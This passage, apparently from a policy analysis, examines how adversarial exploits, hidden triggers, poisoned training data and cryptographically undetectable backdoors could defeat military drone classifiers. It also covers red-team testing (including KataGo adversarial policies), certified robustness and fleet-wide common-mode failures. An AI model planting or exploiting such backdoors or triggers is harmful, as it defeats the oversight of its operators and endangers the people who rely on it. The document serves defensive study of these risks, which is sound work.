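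| Cruder disguise, such as heated panels | Medium | Low | It works until the training images include something similar |
| False sensor signals | Medium | Low to medium | Sensors change slowly, but the enemy can record the signal |
| General corruption of training data | Low to medium | Medium to high | The damage looks like ordinary error, but better training may undo it |
| Hidden trigger | High if engineers reuse the corrupted material, otherwise low | Medium | Only the attacker knows the trigger until its first use |
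| Predictable behavior | Medium to high | Medium | Tactics change less often than weights, and a loss may look like bad luck |

Patterns and disguises have low stealth partly because people can see them. *VFACamou* (2026), which proposes camouflage to fool both people and drones, notes that people easily spot earlier adversarial patterns. A failure to detect a truck might still go unnoticed for some time, but a deception that makes tanks fire on their own side would attract attention immediately. RAND's report says an attack "can only be used once" if the defender discovers it, and estimates that deciding on a remedy takes days to weeks.

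Hidden triggers may last longest because retraining doesn't necessarily remove them. If the corrupted pictures are still in the training data, the new model will learn the same trigger. Hoffman adds that many developers start from a model someone else trained, so a trigger in that model can pass into everything built on it. But the attacker has to plant the trigger early and has little control over it afterward. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues studied tools that let people alter the photographs they post online to spoil any facial recognition system trained on them. One tool, released in July 2020, failed against a recognition method published the following March. The people who had posted the photographs could not change them afterward and had no way to tell whether the alteration had ever worked.

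### An exploit its owner has never tried

The owner of a radar countermeasure can often test it against a captured or copied radar. Someone with an untried exploit against a classifier cannot be sure that it ever worked on the real system or that it still does. If the exploit was developed on a substitute model, that model may differ from the target in some way that matters. If it was developed on a captured drone, the drone's software may be two years out of date. Even the enemy's engineers would not know whether retraining had removed the flaw.

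Testing a stored exploit is risky. The neighbor in the invented case could fit panels to one truck and drive it under a patrolling drone, but the drone might record the panels, and the pictures could then be used to retrain its software. The neighbor also might never learn how the software classified the truck, because the drone would not attack in peacetime. Hoffman similarly writes that repeatedly probing software that guards computer networks may alert the defender. He adds that attackers may encounter autonomous weapons too rarely to probe them at all.

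Whether to check an exploit depends on how confident the owner is that it works. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an attack gains 100 if the exploit works and loses 100 if it does not, and that canceling it gains and loses nothing. A check gives a definite answer but has a 30 percent chance of exposing the exploit, which the owner would notice. An owner who is 90 percent confident can expect 80 by attacking without a check and 63 by checking first. One who is 40 percent confident would lose 20 on average by attacking without a check, but can expect 28 by checking, because a bad result leads to cancellation. With these numbers, the owner should check if its confidence is below about 77 percent. Owners would rarely be that confident in an exploit against a retrained classifier, so they will often need to risk exposing it by checking.

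A state with a spy in the manufacturer's network could receive a copy of every update, test its exploit at home after each one, and repair it when it failed. Hoffman expects attackers to break into networks well in advance for this reason. Such a state would be storing its access to the enemy's software more than any particular exploit, and a technician could end that access by changing a password. Without that access, the best alternative is to keep the means of making exploits, such as captured drones and a trained team, and to prepare a new one shortly before the war.

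These difficulties probably rule out computed patterns as the basis for an opening attack, unless the attacker has the current software. The patterns depend too much on one version of a model, and the field tests suggest they are unreliable even when the attacker knows that version completely. General corruption of training data is also unsuitable, because the attacker cannot tell whether it worked or choose when it does harm. An attack on radar recognition that exists only in simulation is not ready to be stored.

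Cruder disguises and false signals are more plausible, particularly if they exploit a gap in the training data that has lasted through several generations of software. Decoys that exploit a drone's fixed behavior are also more plausible, because an attacker can learn that behavior by watching the drone, without revealing anything. A hidden trigger would be the most dangerous if it worked, since its owner could choose when to use it. But a commander who has never seen it work on the enemy's current software would be rash to rely on it when sending a column across a river.

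## Why peacetime testing cannot rule out an unknown exploit

A defender can't be sure that nobody is withholding an exploit, though anyone who is can rarely be sure that it works. According to the third premise, better testing will not remove the defender's uncertainty, because trials measure performance only under the conditions tested and a force's own red team finds only some of its flaws. An enemy that plans to wait for war also behaves in peacetime much like an enemy with no exploit.

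### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the army with forty thousand drones runs 300 trials, and the software recognizes the truck every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the software fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)^300. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit. The army would need 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1 percent.

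The calculation assumes that the trucks in the trials are a fair sample of the trucks the drones will meet in war. An enemy who chooses what the drones see can make that assumption false. Suppose the arrangement of heated panels that makes the drones miss would appear by accident on one truck in a billion. The army could run a million trials with only a 0.1 percent chance of encountering it, and could correctly report a failure rate below three in a million. If the enemy then puts the panels on every truck when the war begins, the drones will miss all of them.

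Tests can also mislead without any trick by the enemy. In *Artificial Intelligence and War* (2025), Carol Kuntz of CSIS describes an army that trains software to find Russian camps, using photographs of Russian exercises in winter, when the trees are bare. If the invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the camouflage is much better, the software may be too inaccurate to help. Repeated adjustment can make the problem worse. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that engineers who keep tuning a weapon at one test site may fit it to that site. A weapon validated only in temperate Europe might then do badly in the tropics, even if its training images included the tropics.

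An army can reduce these errors by testing in more places and seasons. It can't test the panels until somebody thinks of them.

### A weak player that beat a superhuman Go program

The most thorough experiments on hidden weaknesses involve Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program released in 2019, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

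Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights. A state that had captured a working drone and could feed pictures to its software would have similar access.

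Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the attacker took only 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing at such moments, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

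The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

The attacker plays badly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges rings. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so the estimate gave no useful warning. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

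By then, professionals and enthusiasts had been practicing against KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. Those games were in effect a long test, but the players were trying to play well, and the ring appears only when somebody plays strangely on purpose.

An exploit may be harder to find in war than in Go. The attacker in Go could play as many practice games as it needed, while an enemy of the drone force might have to work from one damaged drone. But the drone force has many more possibilities to test, because an army can repaint its trucks, heat them, cover them or drive them in an odd formation, while a Go player can only place a stone or pass.

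### Repairs that worked against the last attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, 0.08 percent, from positions with rings of stones. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions a move. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of 400 games against the same version examining 4,096 positions a move.

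Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own method of adding examples to its training, which by then had been running for longer. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which is better at relating distant parts of the board. They trained new attackers against each repaired version.

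| Repair | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Added examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row found a new weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and training the attacker took 6 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The other attackers used variations on the ring. A person who has learned to defend against one ring can defend against the rest, but KataGo had to learn each defense more or less separately.

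The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had already met. The attacker that won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions won 4 percent when KataGo examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack requires few resources compared with creating the attack, and they think training against enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely.

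*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that cut the chance of a successful ring attack from 70 to 24 percent. The researchers measured this on 24 recorded games and did not train a new attacker against the network. KataGo's earlier repairs had also done well against old attacks. David Wu, who created KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many unusual combinations to cover with examples.

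The same thing has happened outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an automated attack on software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the software cut successful attacks on its weakest point by 96 percent, from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

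Image classifiers have a longer history of failed defenses, including the 13 that Hoffman cites. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defenses and broke six completely and one partly. Language models have similar trouble. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed attacks almost never worked, but attacks that adapted to the model did much better, and a minor update undid the previous version's gains in resistance.

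A manufacturer may be telling the truth when it reports that its drones resist every known attack, but the army buying them also needs to know how they perform against an attacker who has studied the latest version and can try something new.

### How many of the enemy's exploits a red team would find

A red team is a group that a force authorizes to attack its own systems as an enemy would. Suppose an enemy holds five exploits, and the red team has an 80 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It would find four on average, but its chance of finding all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent.

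| Chance of finding each exploit | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A red team's discoveries probably aren't independent. A team whose members all trained in image recognition may find every exploit that uses paint and none that uses heat. If a team tends to find either all five exploits or none, its chance of finding all five rises toward 80 percent, but its chance of missing all five also rises, from almost zero toward 20 percent.

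A red team can help a lot without finding every exploit. If the army repairs what the team finds, an enemy with a single exploit has only a 20 percent chance that it still works, which is too low to plan an invasion around. But an enemy with all five has a 67 percent chance that at least one still works, and it could try them in turn on the first day.

Two red teams working separately can also estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's flaws. If it also found two-thirds of all flaws, there are about 30. The two teams found 25 between them, so about five remain. But this estimate will be too low if both teams found the same easy flaws. It also leaves out any kind of flaw that neither team knew how to look for, and an enemy with different training might be best at finding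 those.

### Why peacetime quiet is weak evidence

A government that has seen no sign that its rival can defeat its drones still has little reason to think the rival can't, if the rival would usually keep such an exploit hidden. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rival has a working exploit. A rival with an exploit shows no sign of it in 95 percent of years, and a rival without one never shows any sign. Out of 200 governments in this position, 100 face a rival with an exploit, and 95 of those see no sign of it in a given year. The other 100 see no sign either. So after a year with no sign, the chance that the rival has an exploit is 95 out of 195, or about 49 percent.

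If the estimated chance that a rival has an unknown exploit starts at 50 percent, ten quiet years would reduce it to 37 percent, assuming a rival with an exploit has the same small chance of using it every year. But if such a rival has firmly decided to wait for war, the estimate stays at 50 percent however long the peace lasts. In the earlier war example, waiting was the rival's best policy under a wide range of assumptions.

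Accidental faults, such as a worn bearing, are different because their timing doesn't depend on when failure would do the most damage. If a fault had a 50 percent chance of showing up each year, ten years without seeing it would reduce a 50 percent suspicion that it exists to about 0.1 percent. Engineers who gain confidence in a machine from years of good service are therefore usually right to do so.

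If a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has an exploit, a quiet year leaves its estimate at about 5 percent and gives it no reason to assume the worst. It has to base that estimate on other evidence, such as what the rival is researching and whether the rival has obtained any of the drones.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A mathematical proof shows that testing will fail to find some deliberately planted weaknesses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers an army that pays someone else to train its software. A dishonest contractor can hide a backdoor in the model using a digital signature, a code that a program can easily check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks the fine details of each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives whatever answer the contractor wants,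 and otherwise it behaves exactly like a model without the backdoor.

Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered and unaltered models differ. Running more tests won't help, just as making more guesses won't help someone forge a digital signature.

An inspector who could read the model's weights might still notice the part that checks signatures. The 2022 paper therefore includes a second method, in which the contractor tampers with the random numbers used in training. For certain kinds of model, even an inspector who can read the weights cannot detect this backdoor without solving mathematical problems that researchers believe to be intractable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the work to neural networks and language models, again assuming that the inspector can see the full design and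 every weight.

These proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions, some of which may be false. AI systems have recently found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, though a contractor could choose a signature scheme that still appears sound.

The danger is also narrower in practice than in the proofs. A signature hidden in the exact values of pixels would be very hard to paint on a truck, because dust, distance and camera noise would change those values. It would be easier to use against software that receives files, such as a system that sorts intercepted messages or satellite images. The attack also requires a disloyal contractor or an enemy who has broken into the contractor's network. An army can avoid much of the risk by training its own models.

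Trying to detect backdoors is still worthwhile, since many attackers will use cruder methods. Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* describes TrojAI, a US intelligence research program to build software that recognizes models trained on poisoned data. But a clean result from such software can't rule out an undetectable backdoor.

### What certified robustness guarantees

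Engineers can sometimes prove that no change of a certain kind will alter a classifier's answer. This is called certified robustness. In the simple truck classifier described earlier, the weights for the 10,000 pixels were all 0.01 or −0.01, and the photograph of a truck scored 1.5. If an opponent changes every pixel by at most 0.01, the score can fall by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, so it stays above zero and the classifier still reports a truck. The same is true of any change smaller than 0.015 per pixel.

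No number of trials could establish this, because it covers every possible alteration within the limit, including those nobody has thought of. The third premise is false for that kind of change.

But the enemy doesn't have to stay within the limit. Heated panels might change only 200 of the 10,000 pixels, but by 0.8 each. If the panels are in the right places, the score falls by 200 × 0.01 × 0.8, or 1.6, and the system no longer detects the truck. The certificate was correct, but it covered only small changes across the whole picture, and the panels change 2 percent of the pixels by a large amount.

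Engineers can also prove guarantees that cover any change within a patch of limited size. These would be more useful against panels, but a panel that fills 2 percent of the picture from 200 meters away may fill a third of it when the drone is close. Guarantees for large networks also tend to cover only fairly small changes, and obtaining them often makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures.

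A certificate guarantees that small changes to a picture won't change the software's answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the software already mistakes a truck with panels for background, a certificate for that picture only guarantees that it will keep making the mistake when the picture changes slightly.

### Learning the enemy's methods from the enemy

Intelligence can also reveal exploits that testers haven't imagined. A spy may steal the plans for the panels, troops may capture a truck that has the panels, or a satellite may photograph them during an exercise. Suppose intelligence has a 30 percent chance of revealing each of the five exploits, independently of the red team's work. The chance of discovering a given exploit then rises from 80 to 86 percent, and the chance of discovering all five rises from 33 to 47 percent.

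These numbers may understate the value of intelligence, because it can show engineers which attack to defend against, and the Go experiments suggest that defending against one known attack is fairly easy. Intelligence can also reveal a type of exploit that the red team would never have considered. For example, the Chinese exercise in the Gobi Desert gave other armies a public warning to test their targeting software against decoy guns.

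But a careful enemy will show as little as possible, just as the neighbor in the invented case kept its panels out of exercises. Even after an exploit is discovered, the defender still needs to field a remedy. At Hamburg, the Germans understood Window but had no remedy in service.

### Whether automated red teams can outpace the enemy

Automated attackers found weaknesses in KataGo that people had missed for years. An army could continuously run similar attackers against its own drones. It would have an advantage over the enemy because it has the current software, including the weights, doesn't have to hide its tests, and can repair each flaw without waiting for a war to find out whether the flaw was real.

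Finding attacks currently takes much more computing than repairing the program, 18 times as much in the nine rounds of attack and repair, according to Tseng and colleagues. A faster search would therefore help defenders a great deal. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which looks for situations that a game-playing program handles badly. It doesn't have to train a new attacker for each program, and it works on programs of different designs.

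If such methods keep improving, they may weaken the third premise more than anything else does. The enemy can use them too, but it may be searching an outdated copy of the software from a crashed drone. There is little reason to hold an exploit in reserve if it takes months of computing to find and stops working at the next update.

An automated search can only find attacks that its simulator can represent, though. The rules of Go describe everything that can happen in a game, so the attackers' practice games were identical to real ones. A drone simulator might model paint, shadows and fog but give every truck roof the same temperature. The army could run it for a year without discovering the heated panels. Field trials can correct some of these omissions, but they are slow, and somebody has to suspect that heat matters before testing it.

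Each repair also produces a new version of the software, and the search has to start again. An army that updates its drones every month has to finish each search within a month.

Automated red teams could make exploits based on paint or altered images rare and hard to develop, but they seem less likely to find an exploit that depends on unfamiliar equipment or an unusual tactic.

### What the Pentagon does now

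US law requires an independent Pentagon office to assess major weapons under realistic combat conditions before full production. Its testers can imitate an enemy's jammers and decoys, but only those they know about or can think of.

The United States is still building the means to test for attacks aimed specifically at AI. In March 2025 Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel and program manager at DARPA, said that there was no well-developed way to check AI systems already on the battlefield for weaknesses to such attacks. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER, the program he runs to fill that gap. Its teams attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in a series of realistic exercises, adding new methods as they go. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that the teams are developing tools and techniques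 for finding weaknesses. The program lasts 24 months, and since proposals were due in May 2025, it will probably continue into 2027.

SABER covers a wider range of attacks than most laboratory work. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), teams may tamper with the computer that runs a model as well as with the input to its sensors. But the program is limited to software such as classifiers and leaves out large language models, which American headquarters already use to help choose targets.

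The program description for DARPA's *SABER* calls the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown" and says that nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. The danger may be smaller than laboratory results imply, as RAND's desert test suggested for printed patterns, or nobody may yet have made a serious attempt under realistic conditions.

Kuntz argues that the Pentagon's difficulty goes beyond deliberate attacks, because it lacks the tools to predict how accurate an algorithm will be in a battle that differs from its training data. Individual programs sometimes measure their own software very well, she writes, but she found no sign of common measures that a commander could use to compare systems or plan an operation. She wants the defense secretary to give selected commanders the money and authority to spend two to four years developing such tools, in competition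 with the Pentagon's AI office. These commanders would also test new ways of fighting in carefully measured war games. Until the tools exist, she would not let algorithms identify targets for a network that fires weapons.

Her proposals mainly address ordinary change, such as leaves on the trees, and a tool that predicts accuracy from past data would not account for the heated panels. One method she recommends could still help after the war had started. Businesses measure how far new data have drifted from their training data, and an army could do the same with the pictures its drones take. On the first morning of the invasion, a large difference might alert engineers within hours that something was wrong with the trucks. But the drones would have to send their pictures home, and heavy jamming may prevent that.

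## Simultaneous failure across a fleet

The fourth premise is that one exploit can disable every system that shares the weakness, at about the same time. Engineers call the failure of many units at once from a shared cause a common-mode failure.

Eight American F-22 fighters suffered a simultaneous failure on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that everybody knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

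Mechanical parts rarely fail together like this, because the bearings in eight aircraft wear at different rates. Copies of a program are exact, so an input that makes one copy fail will make the others fail too. In practice, drones with identical software differ a little in the input they receive. Two drones approaching the same truck from different directions will capture different images, so the heated panels in the invented case might fool only one of them.

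### Aggregate damage potential

Scharre first defines a single weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do from when it starts to go wrong until a person can correct it. That depends on the size of its warhead, how much ammunition it carries, how far and fast it can go, and how long the correction takes.

He compares two weapons that home on radar signals. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy drone can circle for more than two and a half hours and pick its own target anywhere in a wide area. If a software fault made both weapons mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be more likely to find a friendly radar, and its operator might have no way to call it back.

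Aggregate damage potential is the harm that all the weapons of one type in use at once could do if they failed together. Scharre argues that armies must consider this total, because a software flaw in one weapon probably exists in every identical one. Even if an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than a soldier, a whole fleet making the same mistake could be catastrophic. He calls the worst case "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

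The number of weapons that fail depends on how many are in the air, which may be far fewer than an army owns. Suppose it has 40,000 Harpy-like drones, launches 200 an hour, and takes 90 minutes to realize that they are attacking the wrong targets. Up to 300 drones could make that mistake before launches stop.

Scharre was concerned mainly with weapons that attack the wrong things. Drones that overlook a column of trucks don't do that kind of damage, but their owner loses whatever they were supposed to achieve. The drones in storage have the same flaw, so they would be no more useful as replacements.

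### Why people rarely fail together

Scharre writes that people "tend to be idiosyncratic". Two soldiers in the same situation may reach different conclusions, and thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. A human army therefore has some natural protection against mass failure.

Training weakens that protection. Israeli tank units all repeated their 1967 tactics in 1973, and Vulcan bomber crews all followed the same faulty jamming instructions. Still, the Israeli crews noticed the problem and changed their methods within days, whereas a classifier cannot change until engineers retrain it.

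Human supervisors add little variety if they all accept whatever the software recommends. When the Patriot air-defense system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, its operators had been trained to trust the software, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon.

### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and each has a 5 percent chance of failing, independently of the rest. The army will lose about 50. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the result typically strays from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. Losses will fall between 36 and 64 about 96 percent of the time, and the chance of losing 100 or more is less than one in a billion.

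Now suppose the drones never fail separately, but there is a 5 percent chance that one shared flaw disables them all. The average loss is still 50 drones, but the army has a 95 percent chance of losing none and a 5 percent chance of losing all 1,000. The standard deviation of the loss is 218 drones.

A planner who knows only that the drones are 95 percent reliable can't tell these two fleets apart. If the drones fail independently, the planner can order 1,060 and be fairly sure that at least 1,000 will work. If they share a flaw, extra drones of the same type don't help.

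Even a weak connection between failures matters in a large fleet. If the correlation between any two drones' failures is 0.1, where 0 means they fail independently and 1 means they always fail together, the standard deviation of the number of failures rises from 7 to about 69. The army could then quite easily lose 150 or 200 drones.

A fleet-wide failure is more dangerous when an enemy can choose its date. Suppose an accidental flaw will disable the whole fleet on one random day in ten years of service. The chance that this happens on the first day of a war is about 1 in 3,650, and on most other days the army would have time to recover. An enemy who controls the trigger can cause the failure on the first day of the war. This comparison somewhat understates the danger of accidents, since war exposes equipment to new conditions that make accidental failures more likely.

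### How soon each kind of failure shows

How long a failure lasts depends on when someone notices it. The times below are rough judgments for a drone force in the first days of a war.

| What the drones do | What their owner sees | Time before the owner notices |
|---|---|---|
| Stop working | Drones that idle or crash | Minutes |
| Miss targets | Reports of empty roads | Hours to days |
| Attack decoys | Reports of successful strikes | Days or longer |
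| Attack their own side | Friendly casualties | Minutes to hours, though finding the cause may take months |

A failure that makes a vehicle stop is hard to overlook. In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another company's boat ran into the stalled boat and vaulted over its deck, as videos obtained by Reuters showed.

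A system that misses targets may give no warning until a target gets through. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, attributes the failure to a timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they hadn't treated it as urgent because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

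Decoys can be even harder to recognize, because the owner sees explosions and may count them as successful strikes. Russian planners in 2022 tended to assume that every strike had worked.

An enemy might prefer a failure that is hard to notice. Suppose the army launches 2,000 drones a day. If they crash, a commander might stop the launches after an hour, having lost about 80. If they fly normally but find nothing, it could take three days and 6,000 drones before anyone suspects the software. But an enemy that needs to cross a river on the first morning may not care how soon the defenders notice, as long as they can't repair the drones in time.

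### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, accidentally caused the best-measured failure of shared software. Its Falcon program monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a feature introduced that February. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information for Falcon to examine, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no failure at first because every test and early update accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never read it. The feature passed a stress test, and four updates in March and April worked normally.

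On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out an update that required a particular value for the 21st item in a list that held only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list in the computer's memory and crashed Windows. The program that checked updates before release had approved this one because it was also written for a list of 21 items.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks and hospitals relied on them. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to look for disruption at 2,232 American hospitals and found it at 759, about a third. The disrupted services included medical records, medical imaging and fetal monitoring.

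According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but somebody had to repair each crashed computer by hand. In the hospital scans that measured recovery times, 58 percent of the affected services were back within six hours, and about 8 percent were out for more than two days. More than 97 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online by July 24, and about 99 percent by July 29. The 97 and 99 percent figures include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back online by those dates was lower.

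The damage was limited because the update did not affect Mac and Linux machines, or Windows machines that were offline during the 78 minutes. Running a version of Falcon one or two releases old, which customers could choose to do, probably did not help, though they may have expected it to. The faulty update was a separate file that customers could not delay, and it crashed every version since February's.

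Like the weakness in the invented drones, the flaw did nothing until an input arrived that no test had included. But CrowdStrike delivered that input to millions of computers through its own update system. An enemy with heated panels has to put them in front of each drone, so only the drones sent to look for those trucks would fail on the first morning. If the enemy had broken into the manufacturer's update system, it could cause a failure much more like the one in July 2024.

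CrowdStrike also found the cause quickly because it had just sent out the update, which it could then withdraw. An army whose drones had stopped finding trucks would first have to work out whether the cause was the software, the cameras, the weather or bad intelligence about where the trucks were.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot's failures during the invasion of Iraq had less to do with surprise. On March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy system and fired a missile at it. About a week later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

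A Patriot battery is supposed to recognize friendly aircraft by sending a coded radio signal, which equipment on the aircraft answers automatically. The Defense Science Board found that this system had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it.

The problem was more than a decade old. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, as saying that tests in the early 1990s had already found communications problems when air-defense systems tried to tell friend from foe. Testers had also discovered that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as it did with the Tornado. Ding notes that the Army did not correct this flaw or cover it in operators' training.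 He blames a development process in which soldiers tried the software only when it was nearly finished and major changes had become too expensive.

Diagnosis was also slow. The board worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and concluded that it often had too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. The two shootdowns may not have had the same cause. In the F/A-18 case, several Patriot radars close together were following the same aircraft, and their pulses seem to have created a false ballistic missile track. Ding finds that these "ghost tracks" played no part in the loss of the Tornado.

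Some 60 Patriot units with similar weaknesses took part in the war, but they seldom shot down friendly aircraft because the conditions that led to a mistake were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. A flaw shared by every unit in a fleet may still cause only scattered accidents if nothing triggers it everywhere at once. If Iraq had known how to make coalition aircraft look like missiles at will, it might have caused the same mistake at many batteries in one afternoon.

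Two friendly-fire shootdowns were enough for the military to largely stop using the Patriot. Commanders who suspect a shared flaw can't tell which units are safe, so they may withdraw all of them. This sacrificed a useful defense, since the Patriots had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused any damage. An enemy might likewise disable a drone force by making a few drones attack their own side, if commanders then grounded the rest.

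### How uniform military fleets are

Real fleets are more varied than the example of forty thousand drones with identical software. Some units install an update months before others. A drone with a thermal camera may recognize a truck that one with an ordinary camera misses. Weather also matters, because panels that stand out on a freezing morning may be hard to distinguish from a sun-heated roof in July. In simulation, printed patterns worked much less reliably when one design had to suit every vehicle and angle.

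Sometimes a military has two suppliers for the same job. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes a US Navy test of drone boats in June 2025. L3Harris and Anduril had each written software that let the boats operate on their own, and a flaw in one company's software would not necessarily exist in the other's.

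But different machines may also share software. A month earlier, the Navy had tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle. Crews took until nine the next morning to tow them to shore, and four sailors warned of an "extreme risk to force" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen.

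Anduril answered that large tests are the right place for such problems to appear, and that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed, as Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. That is a reasonable defense for an accidental fault, but it does not apply to a flaw that only an enemy knows how to trigger.

Lattice is also spreading to other equipment. OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025) records that the Army chose it to control weapons that shoot down drones. In 2026 Anduril demonstrated it on a boat built by Voltaic Marine, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Pitches Lattice For Port Defense, Demonstrates Sea Integration At BlueTide*. No public evidence indicates whether the part that failed in May 2025 is also in the Army's version, and product names are not a reliable guide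 to how much code two products share.

Machines with different software may still depend on the same outside service. In August 2025 a worldwide failure of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen Navy drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour. The Navy's drone boats come from several builders, including BlackSea and Saronic, but use Starlink to communicate. Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*, quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who thinks a cheap network that works almost everywhere is worth the risk. Jeans also mentions the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which drew attention to the danger of relying on a single AI supplier. A contract dispute could remove a shared model from many systems without any technical fault.

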